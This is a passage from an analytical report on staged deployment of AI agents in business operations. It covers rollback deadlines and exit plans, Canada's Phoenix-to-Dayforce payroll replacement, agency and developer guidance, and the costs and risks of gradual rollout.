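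The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority already expects banks to have an exit plan for each material outsourcing arrangement. The plan has to cover both an orderly move to another supplier and a sudden exit, such as when the supplier becomes insolvent. An AI agent that handles payments could be a material arrangement too. A bank that plans to bring the agent's work back in-house needs staff who can do it.

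### A rollback with a deadline

People repairing a fault often believe they have nearly fixed it. A rollback plan therefore needs a deadline, such as four hours, after which employees take over the agent's work even if the repair is unfinished. The firm will occasionally switch back just before the repair would have worked, but this is a small loss compared with days of failed requests.

Huo and colleagues advise trying to correct an agent mid-task before rolling back. That is reasonable when one task fails and a second attempt is harmless. But when hundreds of tasks are failing for the same reason, more attempts may only create more cases for people to repair, so the time limit should apply to the whole service.

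The option to reverse a deployment also expires. Suppose the contract for the employees' phone lines ends on 31 March, the supplier withdraws the old model on 30 April, and the reserve staff leave on 30 June. If employees can't take calls without the phone lines, the firm can return the work to them only until 31 March, even if the plan gives a later date. Managers should review the evidence before then and either extend the contract or explicitly decide to let the option expire.

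The firm could find problems like this through a rehearsal. On a quiet morning, it could return refunds to employees for three hours and measure how long they take to log in, find unfinished cases and answer the first customer. This will slow service and could cause errors, so the firm should begin with a small share of refunds. The rehearsal should include some half-finished tasks, because working with tidy records is easier than handling a real failure.

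### Canada's second payroll project

Canada is planning to replace Phoenix with Dayforce, which will combine pay and personnel records. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Lessons learned and applied to HR and pay transformation* explains how the department in charge intends to avoid repeating the mistakes made with Phoenix. The department plans a pilot with three organizations in 2027 and four waves of departments over four years. Before an organization switches, the department will compare the organization's pay in both systems over several pay periods. Managers will use objective measures of readiness to decide at several points whether to proceed.

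The department is still planning how to return to the old system if it can't resolve a problem "quickly". It will need to define "quickly" as a number of hours or pay periods, since a payroll becomes harder to reverse with every run.

The Canadian government is clearing old pay requests before the switch to Dayforce, because existing errors could carry over into the new system. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* gives separate figures for two of the departments in the first wave.

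| Organization | Backlog on 1 April 2025 | Backlog on 30 September 2025 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Services Canada | 4,502 | 1,745 | 61% |
| Public Services and Procurement Canada | 24,176 | 13,464 | 44% |
| All other departments served by the pay centre | 277,843 | 218,444 | 21% |

At the same monthly pace, clearing the remaining requests in the other departments would take about 22 more months, until the summer of 2027. It could take longer if the oldest requests are the hardest, and two thirds of the whole backlog was already more than a year old.

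Giving the first wave priority makes its launch safer but also less representative. Its departments will have cleaner records than many later ones, and one of them is running the project. The third organization, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, doesn't use the central pay advisers at all. A successful pilot would be good evidence that Dayforce can calculate pay, but weaker evidence of how it would work in a large department with thousands of old errors. The department should expect to learn new things from the second wave.

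In January 2026 the Canadian government shortened its schedule for replacing the Phoenix pay system by about three years, from an original completion date of 2034. It did this partly to avoid the cost and complexity of running two pay systems for so long. The shorter schedule also leaves more room for delay, because the vendor's support for Phoenix could end as early as 2036. That is about five years after the new completion date, compared with two years after the old one. Queensland Health lost vendor support for its old pay system before the replacement was ready.

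The change also leaves less time to learn between waves, since four waves over four years are roughly a year apart. A year should be enough to notice a serious fault, which took four months with Phoenix, but may not be enough to fix it and check the fix. The department acknowledges that shortening the schedule increases the risk of exceeding its cost or time estimates. The Phoenix executives removed functions, but the department says it may ask for more time or money instead.

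One of the main lessons from Phoenix was to simplify the pay rules first, but the government has made slow progress. It has standardized about 200 personnel processes but has not agreed on simpler pay rules with the unions. The department is therefore building extra software to handle rules that may remain, at a cost of at least C$4 million a year. The Auditor General of Canada gives a preliminary estimate of more than C$4.2 billion for the whole project, excluding important costs of moving departments over. The department is still deciding how to measure the savings, so it is too early to judge whether ending the overlap sooner is worth the risk.

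### What governments and developers recommend

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and other cybersecurity agencies published their advice on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). They recommend starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and gradually increasing agents' access and independence. Organizations should keep evaluating the agents, take back access after failures, and be able to restore earlier versions. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Until security standards mature, the agencies put reversibility and limiting harm ahead of efficiency.

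The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than many companies' practice. This advice would rule out most payroll work and many billing disputes. A firm that follows it literally may never reach the later stages of a deployment.

Singapore's framework is more permissive. It recommends a gradual rollout that may start with experienced users, more secure tools or lower-risk internal systems. It also recommends testing agents individually and together.

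Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, legally requires developers to design AI systems so that people can oversee them, but only if the systems are high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The requirement would cover an agent that screens job applicants, but generally not one that answers questions about parcels. The article does not require a firm to keep staff who can do the agent's work once it has been stopped.

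The requirement does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, and high-risk systems in areas the Act lists now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. High-risk systems built into products have until 2 August 2028. The delay was partly meant to give companies technical standards to follow first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

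AI developers have given their customers similar advice. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) recommends using the simplest system that works and testing agents extensively in isolated environments. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) recommends starting small, testing with real users and expanding over time.

None of this guidance rests on a study comparing staged deployments of agents with all-at-once ones. The cybersecurity agencies give reasons and hypothetical examples. Singapore's updated framework includes case studies, but only ones supplied by the organizations that deployed the agents. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* illustrates its stages of autonomy with an email agent that was neither deployed live nor tested in an experiment.

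Some individual recommendations have better support. Phoenix is strong evidence for keeping experienced staff until the new arrangement works, and TSB is strong evidence for testing the complete system under a realistic load. Experiments support testing agents in groups and checking whether outside services can recognize repeated requests. There is much less evidence on how many stages to use, how many levels of autonomy to define, or how large a reserve to keep. Firms have to set those numbers based on their own workloads and possible losses.

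### Tired staff, old processes and faster rivals

A long transition is hard on employees, who have to learn a new arrangement while keeping the old one running and may spend months wondering whether they will lose their jobs. After Syndio laid off some employees, others left even though the company wanted to keep them. If this happens during a staged deployment, the firm can lose the people it kept in reserve before it needs them.

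The firm can reduce the uncertainty by guaranteeing jobs until a stated date and paying employees extra to stay. It can also avoid unnecessary stages. If no new kinds of fault appear in the first four types of request and the remaining types are similar, moving several together may be safer than exhausting everyone with six more launches. Delays to a single large launch can be tiring too, as they were at Queensland Health.

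Moving work in stages can also preserve a bad process, because each new part has to fit the old parts around it. Suppose a firm requires three approvals for a refund because of a long-forgotten fraud case, when one would be enough. If it hands the approvals to agents one at a time, it may end up with three agents approving each refund. The cybersecurity agencies suggest considering whether to reduce or eliminate low-value processes before using agents for them. The firm could redesign the whole refund process and try it with a tenth of its customers first.

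Redesigning everything first can cause delays, as Canada's negotiations over pay rules show. The firm should remove steps that are clearly useless and leave the others until it has evidence from the pilot. If the old and new practices clash as badly as they did at MacroMed, the firm should move a whole region or customer group to the new practices together.

Delay can account for more than three quarters of the cost of a staged deployment. Suppose the firm eventually saves 70 salaries a year but takes a year to move all its work at an even pace. During that year it pays, on average, 35 people it would not have needed after a successful wholesale launch. The reserve adds ten salary-years and reviewing the agents' work adds about one, for a total of 46, or nearly eight months of the eventual savings. A firm that wants to reduce this cost should therefore try to collect evidence faster before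 it cuts the reserve or the reviews.

A rival that launches everything at once and succeeds can spend those savings on lower prices. *The Deployment Wall* goes further, arguing that waiting is the most expensive option if the main obstacle is deployment rather than the models. In this view, companies that learn to deploy AI now build an advantage that latecomers can't easily buy. The argument is conceptual, and its author works for a company that sells IT services. It is also stronger against doing nothing than against staging, since a firm running a serious pilot is already learning to deploy agents.

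The same paper cites a finding that about 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit or loss. But a small pilot can succeed without visibly changing a company's profits. If agents halve the cost of tasks that make up 2% of a company's spending, its total spending falls by only 1%. So the finding doesn't establish that pilots often fail, which would be a serious objection to staging. Managers should judge a pilot by its results on the work it covers and extend it promptly if it passes.

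Whether staging is worth eight months of lost savings depends on the loss it might prevent. Phoenix's unplanned spending was more than 30 times its expected annual savings. If staging could reliably prevent a failure that large, it would justify the delay even if the chance of failure were only about 2%. But Phoenix was an extreme case, and staging would not prevent every failure. A firm whose possible loss is closer to one year's savings would need a much higher chance of failure to justify the same delay, and might do better with fewer stages or a shorter trial.
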